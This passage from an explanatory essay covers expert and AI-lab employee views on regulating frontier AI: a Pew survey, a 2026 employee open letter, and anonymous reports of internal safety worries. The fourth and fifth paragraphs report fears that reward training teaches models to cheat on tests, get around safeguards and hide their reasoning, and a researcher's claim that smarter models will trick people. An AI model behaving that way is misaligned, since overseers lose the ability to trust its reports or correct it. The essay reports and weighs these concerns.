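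Pew tried to reach a broader group for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveying about 1,000 American experts it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Most worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Yet, like the public, most had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively or that companies would develop it responsibly. Pew surveyed the experts in 2024, before any American state had passed a law on frontier models.

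### Warnings from inside the laboratories

AI company employees have seen models that pollsters, professors and regulators have not. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them, from several companies, published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. This is a narrower request than one for a general law on release.

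The letter shows that a substantial number of insiders will publicly ask for state involvement, so support for it isn't limited to outsiders who don't understand the technology. The signatories selected themselves, so the letter can't show what most employees think. If 10,000 people could have signed, the 1,100 who did would be 11% of them. The others might have disagreed, not cared, or worried about their jobs.

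Unnamed sources told Axios for a November 24 report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. They worried about concealed reasoning, and that training by reward can teach a model to cheat on its tests and get around its safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", IBTimes UK reports.

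Anonymous testimony like this is hard to weigh. Readers don't know which teams the sources work in or how many colleagues would contradict them, and satisfied employees have less reason to talk to journalists. Stories about models too powerful to release can also make the companies that built them look good. On the other hand, employees who own shares in their company stand to lose money if it delays its products. The AI Security Institute's research on monitoring also independently supports the claim about concealed reasoning.

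The sources agreed more about the problem than about how to solve it. Some thought the companies could fix it, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic responded that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Outsiders can't yet check whether the fears are justified or whether the companies' assurances are reliable.

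Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". If they testified to Congress, legislators could question them about what they had seen and compare their accounts with the companies' records. To testify, many employees would need broader protection from retaliation than California's law gives them.
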